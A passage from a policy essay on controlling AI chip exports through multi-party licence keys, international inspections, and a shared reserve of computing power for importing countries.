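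Sharing keys between a ministry, a court and a legislature would restrain a single official, but not a leader who controlled all three. If countries share the keys, control depends on who holds the majority. Suppose there are five keys and every licence needs three signatures. If exporting countries hold three keys, they can stop the chips without anyone else's agreement. If importing countries hold three, they can approve any use, and the exporters lose control. If each side holds two and a neutral party holds the fifth, the neutral party decides every dispute. Even then, if firmware enforces the licences, the US could order Nvidia to sign a version that ignores the agreed system.

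International inspectors could check both sides of an agreement by counting an importer's chips and examining the licensing authority's records to see which applications it refused and why. But importers would have to trust the inspectors with access to sensitive sites. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq.

Inspectors also cannot supply chips that an exporter refuses to sell. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* therefore recommends that dependent countries build a shared reserve of computing power, because if there is no fallback, others can ignore the rules when it matters most. A reserve of American chips could keep hospitals and emergency services running through a dispute over new sales, unless the chips had an off-switch and the exporter stopped renewing their licences.
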